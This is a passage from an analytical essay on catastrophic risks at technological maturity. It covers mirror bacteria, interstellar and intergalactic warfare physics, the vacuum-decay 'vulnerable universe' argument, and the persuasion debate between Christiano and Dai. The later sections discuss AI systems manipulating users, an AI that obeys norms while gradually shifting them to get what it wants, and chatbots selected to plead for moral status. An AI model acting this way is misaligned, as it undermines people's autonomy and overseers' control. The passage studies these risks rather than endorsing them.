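Shulman's defences can end a pandemic because a human disease needs human hosts. Once the disease stops spreading, it dies out and people can go outside again. A germ that could live in soil and rivers would remain outside even after it stopped spreading between people.

Mirror bacteria are the most worrying candidate. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from the left-handed form of amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all of these molecules at once.

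*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) examines how mirror bacteria might infect humans and other organisms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by their molecular shape. The body usually has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces before it can produce antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small gaps in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy animals normally clear them. Mirror bacteria that got in the same way might keep multiplying. They would not need special adaptation to a host, so they might infect humans, an unusually wide range of other animals, and possibly plants.

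Outside the body, viruses and other predators keep ordinary bacteria in check. The viruses that infect bacteria could not reproduce in mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might fail to digest them. Mirror bacteria could not use many of the nutrients that other organisms produce, which would put them at a disadvantage. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments, including living hosts, contain enough of these for mirror versions of common bacteria to grow.

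The group of 38 concluded that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, and thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away. They did not want to restrict work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and are useful in medicine.

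The evidence is much better for mirror molecules than for whole mirror organisms. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a 2026 Straits Times opinion article by scientists at the National University of Singapore, supports the warning but describes many of the risks as extrapolations. Nobody can confirm that mirror bacteria would outcompete ordinary ones, or cause deadly infections in many species, without creating the organism. Researchers can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules.

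Scientists and governments have largely accepted the warning so far. Two of the scientists behind it wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, quoted by the United Nations University, calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the subject, not an agreed scientific finding.

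In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set out research that federal money may not support. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. No binding global ban exists, and rules about public funding don't apply to most private laboratories. The underlying science is advancing. The Straits Times article describes a synthetic cell that researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled from non-living components in 2026. The cell could grow and divide for a few generations, but it had ordinary handedness and was not fully alive. The article also cites Amodei's view that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

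RAND's *Mirror Life* calls prevention the only reliable defence, because once a mirror organism existed, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from making one. At technological maturity, anyone with a good enough laboratory could make one, so prevention becomes Bostrom's problem of policing.

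Blocking might also be more practical by then. Adamala and colleagues reject countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics and mirror viruses mainly because people could not deploy them at sufficient scale throughout the world's ecosystems. A civilisation with something like Freitas's microscopic monitors might be able to work at that scale. The reversed molecules that hide mirror bacteria from immune cells would also make the bacteria easy for a purpose-built sensor to identify, since almost nothing else in nature is made that way. This is conjecture about machines that may be impossible, and the monitors would have to clear soil and seabed faster than the bacteria could grow back. Releasing a mirror virus to kill the bacteria would add another risk, because the virus could evolve too.

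### Protecting people but not ecosystems

Filters, heat and ultraviolet light work regardless of the handedness of a microbe's molecules, so people in well-sealed buildings could keep mirror bacteria out by the same means as any other germ. Adamala and colleagues accept that countermeasures might give limited or local protection. Local protection could be enough for a human population, though not for a rainforest.

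If the plants outside died, people would still have enough oxygen for a very long time. The decay of all living matter on Earth would use up only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Food would run out much sooner. Sterilising a crop after harvest makes it safe to eat, but doesn't help if the crop dies before then.

Shulman estimates that growing food indoors takes thousands of square feet of greenhouse per person. At 2,000 square feet per person and $700 per square foot, protecting greenhouses for eight billion people to the BSL-4 standard would cost about $11,000 trillion, or roughly a century of the world's present output. Mass production and lower standards for greenhouses would cut this a great deal, and people might learn to make food without plants. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, even the full cost would be about a tenth of one year's output.

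A rich enough civilisation could probably keep its people alive through the collapse of the biosphere if it built shelters beforehand, but it could not shelter most wild species. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether the survivors could later restore what they had lost, and partly on how much of the world's value lies in creatures other than people.

### Sealed habitats, backups and other bodies

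Sealed habitats would protect the people alive at the time, but residents would lose the open air and much of their freedom. They would depend on pumps, filters and power supplies, a kind of dependence that worries Manheim. Whoever controlled the air supply could also control the residents, so a habitat built to keep out disease might help to lock in a tyranny. The habitats would also have to be sealed before anyone infected entered. A disease that spreads without symptoms could come in with the last arrivals unless the residents tested everyone and kept smaller groups apart.

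Backups would protect the civilisation but would not bring back the people killed in the attack. People could store seeds, genomes and frozen embryos in many places, some of them far from Earth, along with the knowledge and machines needed to start again. Those who restarted the civilisation would have to stay in sealed habitats, or redesign themselves and their crops to resist infection, if mirror bacteria still covered the Earth.

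People with non-biological bodies would not need breathable air, farmland or an immune system. Nobody knows whether a machine could carry a human mind, or whether a copy would be conscious or the same person as the original. If the transfer worked, people could spread out, keep spare copies of themselves and live where germs can't survive. They would also take on the weaknesses of machines, including the vulnerable infrastructure in Christiano's counterpoint, and an intruder in their software might be able to alter them directly. Many people would presumably refuse to change, and they and the biosphere would remain vulnerable to attack.

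## War between star systems and between galaxies

People or machines that had spread to many star systems could not all die from one plague or one poisoned atmosphere. They could still attack one another, and the distances between them would affect the resources each attack required. *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (Gray, 2021) examines the Kardashev scale, which writers on such wars often use to rank civilisations by energy use. A Type III civilisation can use the energy of a whole galaxy.

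### Two galaxies at war

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a detailed case for the defender in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, later presented it to a wider audience. Millidge imagines a civilisation in the Milky Way defending itself against an equally powerful one in Andromeda, a galaxy 2.5 million light years away. Both have invented everything they can. He excludes faster-than-light travel and other departures from known physics, and assumes that hostile ideas cannot turn either civilisation against itself.

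The attacker can use lasers, projectiles that travel close to the speed of light, or ships that slow down on arrival and invade. In Millidge's scenario, the defender moves its people and machines away from stars and planets before an attack, into billions of habitats that change orbit at random. It watches the space around its galaxy with a vast network of sensors and keeps lasers ready to push projectiles off course. It also hides spare factories on obscure orbits and keeps enough weapons to retaliate.

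He concludes that a prepared defender would need far fewer resources than its attacker. A war would last millions of years and the attacker would lose more than it could gain, so only hatred or ideology would give anyone a reason to fight one. But he adds that a surprise attack could cripple a civilisation that had not prepared, that anything on a predictable orbit stays exposed, and that the defender's advantage shrinks when the two sides are close together. Some of his numbers are wrong, and correcting them shows which parts of the argument depend on them.

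### Lasers

Millidge pictures stars surrounded by Dyson spheres, which are shells or swarms of collectors that capture a star's light, with lasers that can all aim at the same place. He thinks transmitters thousands of kilometres wide could focus on a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. But even a perfect beam spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot is about

*r* = 1.22 × *λL* / *D*,

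where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the transmitter. With a wavelength of one micrometre and a distance of 2.5 million light years, a spot 100 kilometres in radius needs a transmitter about 3 × 10¹¹ metres wide. That is 2 astronomical units (AU), or twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A transmitter 1,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot 29 million kilometres in radius, and the Earth would catch only about one part in 20 million of the beam.

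Millidge estimates that seeing details one kilometre across in Andromeda would take a telescope array roughly 100 AU wide, which is about right. Lasers obey the same formula, so focusing a beam to a spot 100 kilometres across at that distance would take an array about a hundredth as wide, which is 1 or 2 AU depending on the wavelength.

The correction does little to weaken his argument, because a Dyson sphere the size of the Earth's orbit is already 2 AU wide. A small transmitter would have been impractical anyway. One 1,000 kilometres wide would have to handle light more than 300 billion times as intense as sunlight on Earth to send out the Sun's whole output, compared with about four times for one 2 AU wide. The main difficulty is keeping lasers spread over 300 million kilometres in step to within a fraction of a micrometre. This would break no known law of physics, but nobody has shown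 how to do it.

Two web essays that doubt intergalactic lasers make mistakes that overstate how hard such lasers are to build. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, correctly objects that his transmitters are too small. But it gives the required width as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, hundreds or thousands of times more than its own formula gives for a 100-kilometre spot. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) calculates that a planet-sized transmitter would produce a spot 2.9 × 10⁹ metres wide, but converts this to 20 AU instead of 0.02 AU, so its conclusion that lasers are ineffective between galaxies does not follow.

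Millidge also overstates how quickly a beam would destroy the Earth. He describes a combined beam of 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would need about 2 milliseconds, not the 10 microseconds he gives. Wiblin repeats the mistake, giving "a few microseconds". The attacker would still have far more power than it needs, since the focused light of one star like the Sun could boil the oceans in about ten seconds and pull the planet apart in a week.

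Fixed targets are therefore hopelessly exposed, and a laser gives no warning because nothing travels faster than light. Moving targets are much safer. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Suppose a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, just after the light that the attacker will see has left it. Ignoring gravity, it will have moved this far from its expected position when the beam arrives:

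| Distance to the attacker | Age of the attacker's information | How far the habitat has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 5 million years | about 1,000 AU |
| Nearest star | 8.4 years | 265,000 km |
| One light-hour | 2 hours | 7 km |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 m |

Dodging takes a tiny fraction of the energy needed to guarantee a hit. If the habitat weighs a million tonnes, changing its speed by one metre per second takes about 5 × 10⁸ joules with a perfect engine, roughly what a household uses in a couple of weeks. The attacker has to cover a circle 1,000 AU in radius. Delivering enough energy to vaporise a metre of steel everywhere in that circle takes about 5 × 10³⁹ joules, some 10³¹ times as much. Real engines waste energy, but nowhere near enough to close that gap.

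The attacker's 10³⁵-watt beam could still sweep one habitat's circle in 13 hours. Sweeping a billion habitats, each in its own circle, would take about 1.5 million years, and sweeping the whole disc of the Milky Way would take about as long as the universe has existed. This defence requires the habitats to be far apart as well as moving randomly, because one sweep destroys everything inside its circle.

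Millidge points out that dispersal also slows thinking, because the parts of a mind spread over a large region have to wait for signals from one another. A civilisation that wants the fastest possible minds has to pack them together, which makes them good targets. It can't wait for signs of danger before dispersing them, because the first sign of a laser attack is the beam itself.

He suggests that a few essential machines could shelter behind a black hole. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that a black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards and concentrates it along the line behind the hole. This is a sound objection to treating the hole as a simple shield. It also points out that scattered habitats give off as much heat as concentrated ones if they use as much energy, so they would remain visible. An attacker who relied on lasers would still see only where they had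 been.

### Projectiles near the speed of light

A projectile can correct its course using sensor readings taken on the way, so it can follow a habitat that would escape a laser. It needs no explosive because its motion carries so much energy. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that each kilogram moving at 90% of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as 28 megatons of TNT would release.

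But the defender can see it coming. Light from the launch arrives after a time *L*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, and the projectile arrives after *L*/*v*, where *v* is its own speed. The warning time is the difference:

*L* × (1/*v* − 1/*c*).

| Distance at which the defender detects it | Warning at 0.9*c* | Warning at 0.99*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
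| 1,000 light years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 4.2 light years | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| One light-hour | 6.7 minutes | 36 seconds |

Greater speed favours the attacker. Going from 90% to 99% of the speed of light takes less than five times as much energy but cuts the warning time by a factor of 11. At 99.9%, the projectile needs about 16 times as much energy as at 90%, and a defender who sees it launched from Andromeda has only 2,500 years to respond. Dust along the way does more damage at higher speeds, which limits how fast an attacker can send the projectile.

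Millidge argues that deflection is easy because the defender only has to nudge the projectile, and space is so empty that it will then almost certainly hit nothing. This is right if the defender detects the projectile early. If the defender of an Earth-sized planet sees a projectile leave Andromeda at 0.9*c*, a sideways push of little more than a thousandth of a millimetre per second would make it miss, provided that it could not steer back.

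At one light-hour, deflecting the projectile is much harder. The critique allows the defender 4,000 seconds, but this is the projectile's whole travel time. Light from the projectile takes 3,600 of those seconds to reach the defender, leaving 400. The defender's beam then takes about 190 seconds to reach the projectile, so only about 210 seconds remain to push it aside. Moving it by the Earth's radius in that time requires a sideways speed of 30 kilometres per second.

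The defender also has to hit the projectile. If the projectile can accelerate sideways at one metre per second every second, about a tenth of Earth's gravity, then at one light-hour it could be anywhere in a circle about 7,000 kilometres in radius when the beam arrives. At one light-minute the circle shrinks to 2 kilometres, but only 3.5 seconds remain before impact. Fuel limits how long the projectile can keep dodging, so the defender has another reason to engage it early.

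Energy is not the defender's main problem, though the critique presents it as one. The critique estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take 10²⁰ joules, which is about a millionth of the projectile's kinetic energy at 0.9*c*. Even if the shorter time available raised the energy needed 19-fold, the attacker would still have used about 60,000 times as much energy as the defender. The deflection would take several hundred thousand times all the power people now use, but a defender with a Dyson sphere could supply it easily.

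The outcome therefore depends mostly on how far away the defender can detect a small, cold, dark object. Millidge expects defenders to detect projectiles, because they would be unlike anything natural in intergalactic space, but accepts that hiding might prove easier than detection. The defender could also scatter dust on the likely routes. A one-milligram grain would strike a projectile at 0.9*c* with the energy of 28 tonnes of TNT. A screen with one such grain per square metre, covering a disc as wide as the Earth's orbit, would weigh about as much as an asteroid 40 kilometres across. The screen would protect in only one direction, and the grains would drift.

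The attacker could also send projectiles that split into swarms near their targets. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missile defence, the damage could then grow even if the defender's spending kept pace with the attacker's. The defender's energy advantage protects it only if it has enough lasers in the right places to aim at every fragment.

### Invasion fleets

An attacker who wants to own another galaxy must send something that can stop there. A ship that brakes with rockets must carry its braking fuel for the whole journey. If its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship slowing from 0.9*c* must have a mass of about 2.5 million tonnes when it starts braking for every tonne that arrives. Slowing from 0.5*c* reduces this to 243 tonnes, but the lower speed gives the defender 2.5 million years of warning.

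*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* points out that the ship could avoid carrying that fuel by using a magnetic sail, which would slow it by dragging against the thin gas between the stars. Millidge had already considered such sails and argued that the drag would make the ship glow. A braking rocket would also point its exhaust towards the defender, so either method would probably reveal the fleet long before it could act.

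He therefore expects invasion only after a long bombardment has damaged the defender's sensors. The attacker would have to fire blindly, because it could not see the results of its first laser strike until 5 million years after firing it. It would then send small self-replicating probes to settle in the ruins and build weapons much closer to their targets. As with replicators on Earth, one surviving probe could be enough, so the defender would have to keep watching its whole galaxy while under attack.

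### Shorter distances

The same calculations favour the defender much less within a star system. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) describes Hibberd's work on how far away lasers built to push spacecraft would have to be for the Earth to be safe. The distance depends on the size of the laser. By the formula above, a 50-gigawatt array 10 kilometres wide could concentrate light 35,000 times as intense as sunlight at Earth on a target 1 AU away. At nearly 190 AU, the beam would still be as intense as sunlight at Earth.

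In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg reaches a similar view about distance. A missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, so the target has time to move, but everything in Earth orbit is close together and in danger from lasers, missiles and debris. He concludes war looks unlikely at some scales but not others. Better travel between stars could make each star system easy to reach, and he doubts that several hostile powers could share one. Across a galaxy, conflicts might again take too long to organise. He calls the matter very unclear.

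Dispersal may already help defenders in orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence, because an attacker has to destroy so many of them. But the satellites follow predictable paths and an attacker can reach them within seconds, so they lack the unpredictability and distance of Millidge's habitats.

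*Colder War* takes a much grimmer view of space in general, in which mutual deterrence fails and pre-emptive strikes become almost certain. Deterrence does face a difficulty in space, because the victim has to know whom to punish, and a projectile that changed course and then coasted in the dark might not reveal where it came from. Scattered habitats make it harder for an attacker to find and destroy all of a victim's weapons, but a civilisation that still lives on one planet lacks that protection.

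### Whether conquest could pay

Whether war is a bad investment, as Millidge claims, depends on the value of what the attacker captures as well as the resources the attack uses. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman agrees that distance, dust and the energy needed for high speeds make it hard to send weapons to another star. But he points out that a star releases its energy over billions of years. If an attack uses a thousand years of one star's output and the winner holds the captured star for a billion years, the winner gains a million times the energy it used. An attacker who cared only about the average return could accept a one in 100,000 chance of success.

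The defender could remove this incentive by using up its resources before the attacker arrived. Shulman suggests that it might put its stars into black holes, extract most of their usable energy and spend it on weapons, leaving little of value to capture. He compares this to scorched earth, the practice of destroying whatever an invader could use. He says he does not know which side these considerations favour overall.

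Much of the disagreement may depend on whether anyone can fuse ordinary hydrogen quickly outside a star, which Shulman says is exceedingly hard. Millidge's habitats carry hydrogen for their own fusion reactors. If such reactors work well, people can leave the stars, divide up the fuel and use it quickly in an emergency, all of which helps the defender. If they don't, habitats may have to stay near stars or rely on scarcer fuels, and each star remains a fixed target and a prize that lasts billions of years. Black holes could supply energy instead, but large ones are also hard to move.

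Some attackers would not care about profit. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation whose only moral aim is to reduce suffering and which wants to take resources from neighbours who cause it. Unequal powers are another exception. If deflecting a projectile takes a 60,000th of the resources needed to launch it, an owner of 100 billion stars could still overwhelm an owner of one. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his assumption that the galaxies are equal, an objection also raised in the anonymous critique.

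### When one settlement can endanger the rest

Dispersal protects a civilisation because most disasters are local. Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that some disasters might not be local. If any settlement could destroy the whole galaxy, by accident or on purpose, each new settlement would add to the danger. Stone thinks the galaxy's destruction is almost inevitable unless an extremely widespread and effective system of government prevents it. The argument is now known as the vulnerable universe hypothesis, after Bostrom's vulnerable world.

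Suppose each settled star system has a one in a trillion chance per century of setting off such a disaster. The risk would be negligible for a civilisation with one system. With 100 billion systems acting independently, the galaxy would have about a 90% chance of getting through one century, but only about a one in 20,000 chance of getting through 100. As the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out, a galaxy of 100 billion systems goes through 100 billion centuries' worth of this kind of risk every century.

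A few settlements can still be safer than one. Suppose each also has an independent 1% chance per century of a local disaster that destroys only itself. With *N* settlements, the risk of losing everything in a century is about

0.01^*N* + *N* × 10⁻¹².

The first term is the chance that local disasters destroy every settlement, and the second is the chance that somebody destroys the galaxy. The total is lowest with about six settlements. Further settlements add almost no protection against local disasters but keep raising the risk to the galaxy. The numbers are invented, but they show how spreading out can lower the total risk at first and then raise it.

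Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a disaster that distance would not contain. In modern physics, empty space is filled with fields, and the properties of particles depend on the state of those fields. The Higgs field, for example, gives electrons their mass. It may have settled into a state that is stable against small disturbances but does not have the lowest possible energy, like a ball resting in a hollow high on a mountainside. If the field in some region of space got past the barrier between the two states, it would fall into the lower one and release energy.

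A small region would normally collapse again, because its boundary costs energy to maintain. For a bubble of radius *R*, the energy is roughly

4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*,

where *σ* is the energy in each unit of the boundary's area and *ε* is the energy released by each unit of volume. The boundary matters most when the bubble is small, and the volume matters most when it is large. Past a radius of 2*σ*/*ε*, growth releases more energy than it costs, and the bubble expands at almost the speed of light. Inside it, particles would have different masses, so atoms as we know them could not survive. Nobody outside would get a useful warning, and no known barrier would stop it. It would cross the Milky Way in about 100,000 years.

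It is uncertain whether this can happen. Calculations based on the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our vacuum may be unstable in this way, but that it would typically last vastly longer than the present age of the universe before decaying by itself. These calculations assume that today's theory holds at energies far beyond anything physicists have tested. Undiscovered particles could make the vacuum completely stable or less stable than it seems.

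That anyone could trigger the decay is a further conjecture. Cosmic rays have collided with more energy than any particle accelerator can produce, apparently without triggering it. A violent collision would do so only if its energy formed a bubble above the critical size. Stone supposes that an experiment might need at least the energy of a star, and nobody has designed one that would work. If even a mature civilisation could not trigger the decay, adding settlements would not increase this risk.

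Stone's other examples include self-replicating warships, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself) and faster-than-light travel that could disrupt cause and effect. Stone's estimate of the chance that any such danger is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day between 20% and 70%. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that people could defend against most of these disasters, including replicating probes, and that the others depend on doubtful physics. In most modern theories of time travel, for example, only self-consistent histories can happen, so nobody could use a paradox as a weapon.

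Even vacuum decay could not destroy everything. Sandberg calls it "only a local problem" on the largest scale, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than the bubble of decay could follow. A bubble that started today would never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away. Settlers who left in opposite directions could therefore eventually be safe from one another's mistakes, but settlements in the Milky Way and Andromeda would remain within reach of each other because gravity is pulling the two galaxies together.

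Within a galaxy, the remaining protection is to stop anyone from starting the disaster. Stone considers limiting how many stars each group may own, which could work if a disaster needs enormous energy and groups can't combine their resources. A powerful enforcer could uphold the limit, but people would lose some freedom. Alternatively, similar AI systems could run every settlement, or civilisations might come to agree on moral questions and so not want to take the risk. Some of Stone's readers suggested sending AI monitors with each group of settlers.

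If Millidge is right about war, strong defences would make conquest rare, but they would also make a ban on dangerous experiments harder to enforce, because a settlement that can hold off an invader can also hold off a galactic police force. Whoever sends out settlers would therefore need to build in monitoring before the settlers leave. If every settlement used the same monitoring system, a single flaw could leave them all unmonitored.

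## The view that minds are harder to defend than bodies

Shields, filters and distance protect people by keeping harmful things away from them. Conversation is much harder to block, because people want to hear from one another and could not run a civilisation without it. An attacker who could change what people want just by talking to them might not need weapons, and might gain control of the victims' defences.

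### Christiano's two arguments

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) asks whether people with well-behaved AI systems could keep up with hostile systems by copying whatever those systems do to gain influence. Two of the ways he thinks this could fail involve persuasion.

He calls one of them "persuasion as fragility". Suppose an AI pursues whatever Paul wants, and is too strong for anyone to defeat. An attacker can still change what Paul wants, and the AI will then work for the attacker's ends with all its skill, although nobody has tampered with it. Giving Paul a stronger AI doesn't help. It gives the attacker more to gain, and someone who commands a million tonnes of defensive machines may be no harder to persuade than someone who commands none.

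Christiano accepts that Paul could protect himself through isolation, by refusing to talk to anyone except in tightly controlled settings where manipulation is very difficult. But while people may be fairly content to live behind walls that keep out dangerous objects, losing contact with other people would be a much greater sacrifice, and many would refuse to make it. This is Christiano's main reason for thinking that manipulation might be a worse problem than physical danger.

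His other argument, "asymmetric persuasion", is that some values may be easier to argue people into than others. Imagine two movements with equal resources and equally good AI. One tells its listeners that they deserve more than they have, and the other asks them to give most of their wealth to strangers. The second movement could copy the first's missiles if they were better, but it can't copy the first's message without giving up the values it wanted to spread.

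Even a modest difference in defection rates would matter over time. Suppose a generous movement and its rival each start with half the population. Every year 3% of the generous movement's members defect, while 1% of the rival's members move the other way. The generous movement's share then falls towards a quarter. If nobody left the rival, the generous movement would eventually disappear, even if the rival never lied or made threats.

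### No agreed test for manipulation

A defence against manipulation has to let ordinary persuasion through, so it must distinguish between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, writers often describe manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but there is no well-supported theory of what it is. For example, whether it is manipulative to make someone feel guilty about a plan may depend on whether the plan is seriously wrong. A machine that screened messages for manipulation would therefore have to take a position on moral questions.

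*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, suggests that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. It also discusses defining deception by AI as any output that is false or leads people to believe something false, which avoids having to decide whether a machine has intentions. This definition is easier to apply, but it treats deliberate fraud and honest mistakes alike.

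People also cannot solve the problem by refusing to change. In *Premise one*, Ammann argues that any realistic account of human values has to treat them as malleable, and distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Someone who gives up a prejudice after meeting its victims has changed their values, and most people would welcome that change.

A comparison with computers shows why this matters for defence. Suppose an attacker breaks into the computer that controls a habitat's airlocks and alters one line of its program. The engineers compare the program with a stored copy, find the altered line and restore the original. They might have to search for a copy made before the break-in, but they all agree on what the program should do.

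Suppose the attacker instead spends two years talking to Maria, who has the final say over the airlocks, and convinces her that a hostile neighbour has a right to rule the habitat. Suppose also that her friends can restore her mind from a backup. Maria refuses. She has thought about the question for longer than they have, can give her reasons, and sees the restoration as the real attack. If her AI does what she wants, it will help her stop them. The backup doesn't help until somebody decides whether the earlier or the present Maria has the right to choose.

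Maria could have left instructions two years earlier to restore her if she ever took the neighbour's side. That would have protected her from this attacker, but it would also have stopped her from changing her mind if the neighbour had been right. Similar instructions left in 1780 would have stopped a slave owner from becoming an abolitionist.

Maria also had no reason to raise the alarm, since a false belief feels like a true one to the person who holds it. Other people might notice the change, unless the attacker has persuaded them too. Once most of the population agrees with her, an election or a public inquiry will confirm the result of the attack.

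*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers an AI that wants to fill the universe with matter arranged for maximum pleasure, but also wants to respect society's norms. The essay warns that such a system might obey the norms at every step while gradually shifting them until they allowed what it wanted.

### Dai and Christiano on filtering messages

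The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that an obedient AI can protect its user at all. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he argued that people make many mistakes about their own interests. An AI that defers to those mistakes to keep its user in charge will, he said, do worse than one that skilfully pursues the user's true goals, and hostile systems will exploit the difference.

Christiano replied that the AI he has in mind would serve what people would want on reflection, which includes gaining resources and staying in control of them. This would make "persuasion as fragility" less dangerous, because Paul's AI could treat a sudden change in his opinions as a sign that something is wrong instead of acting on it. But Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a precise definition of what a person would want on reflection. The AI would have to judge which of Paul's changes of mind to accept,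 and Paul could find it hard to correct a mistake.

In a later exchange, Dai asked how people could avoid manipulative messages except by retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AI systems and blocking everyone else. Christiano thought people wouldn't have to go that far. He said that in a well-regulated place, attackers usually can't force a message on someone, just as they usually can't shoot someone. He would ignore most strangers, and automated systems would read each message before he did and tell him what effect the sender probably intended.

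Christiano's main argument is that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker can predict that a message will lead him to do something for reasons he would reject, an equally capable defender can predict this too and warn him. Senders could also be required to put down a deposit, which they would lose if he later judged that they had harmed him. With a deposit of $1,000, an attacker would lose an average of $10 per message even if the defender caught only one manipulative message in a hundred. That would make spam unprofitable, but it would do little to deter someone who hoped to take over a planet's defences.

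Dai then described a harder case, in which an attacker tells an AI to steer Christiano towards a particular doctrine through what looks like a normal conversation about philosophy, over many years if necessary. The conversation might depend on an error that neither Christiano nor his own AI could detect, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

Christiano filled in the details with an attacker who thinks of several natural things to say, each of which a sincere person could say, and always picks the one that helps the doctrine most. In a simple model, each honest remark moves the listener's confidence in the doctrine up or down by about one unit, with no overall tendency. After 100 remarks, it will typically have moved about 10 units in one direction or the other. If the attacker picks the most favourable of ten possible remarks each time, each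 remark moves it about 1.5 units towards the doctrine on average, so 100 remarks move it about 150 units.

A defender who could measure the effect of each remark would become suspicious after only four or five. But honest discussion would also move the defender steadily towards a doctrine if the doctrine were true, and the defender never sees the remarks that the attacker rejected. Christiano thinks this difficulty arises only when the right answer depends on information that other people have and he and his AI lack. Otherwise his AI could work out where honest discussion should lead.

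Dai considered another kind of filter, which would predict what he might say if nobody had manipulated him and flag anything outside that range. The filter would then flag his new ideas as suspicious, and his own AI might advise him to keep them to himself. The filters' predictions of what people would think would start to determine moral progress. If the filters were wrong, people might be unable to work together to fix them, because nobody could tell whether a proposed correction was sincere or part of an attack. A defence against manipulation could therefore cause lock-in by itself.

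Overall, Christiano thought the problem "may be too hard for civilization to cope with", though not especially hard in principle. He hoped people would put off difficult moral questions until rapid technological change was over, but worried that they would keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to interfere. A civilisation at technological maturity has reached the end of that change, so it can no longer defend itself by putting off these questions.

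### Lasting damage without a violent takeover

Dai's list of unusual ways AI could cause disaster includes "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". Memetic warfare means using ideas that spread from person to person as weapons. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quotes this line but thinks such an extreme outcome is unlikely. He expects persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, leaving society moderately worse at working out what is true.

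Even this could be serious, because a society that reasons badly is worse at noticing and solving its other problems. Kokotajlo mentions a greater risk of world war, revolution and terrorism. He also argues that people could lose the chance to prevent an AI takeover long before it happened, by becoming unable to recognise the danger. In a mature civilisation, the people who maintain the shields and sensors would reason badly too, which could raise the residual risk from every other kind of attack.

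The Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier version of *Persuasion Tools* begins with another of Dai's predictions, that systems would produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. He thought people would then be unable to join a discussion without risking their values. In a reply quoted alongside it, someone asks whether most people already live in such a world. People who often meet others who argue better than they do may be wise to ignore the arguments and consider only who is making them. This protects them from manipulation but prevents them from learning from a stranger who is right.

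Persuasion could do permanent damage by making existing beliefs harder to abandon. If 5% of an ideology's followers left in each generation and nobody joined, half would be gone after about 14 generations. If AI tutors and companions cut that rate to 0.05%, it would take nearly 1,400 generations. Moral progress might almost stop even though the number of ideologies stayed the same. People might also use these tools to strengthen their own convictions, which would entrench some errors because nobody's convictions are entirely correct.

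All of this could happen without anyone planning it. Kokotajlo has suggested that if companies keep whichever chatbots users respond to, they may end up with chatbots that plead for moral status and denounce laws unfavourable to chatbots.

The AI researcher Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, is unsure whether persuasion is a separate threat, a part of the alignment problem or just one of the ways AI will change the world. She thinks the greater danger may come after people have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if they are still not "philosophically competent" enough to handle persuasive technology. Even if every AI then did exactly what its user asked, people might still argue one another into a terrible and permanent mistake. An honest AI could also mislead them by accident. Developers can check a system's answers in arithmetic, but they have no clean way to judge which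 answers are right in moral philosophy, so they may reward arguments that merely convince people.

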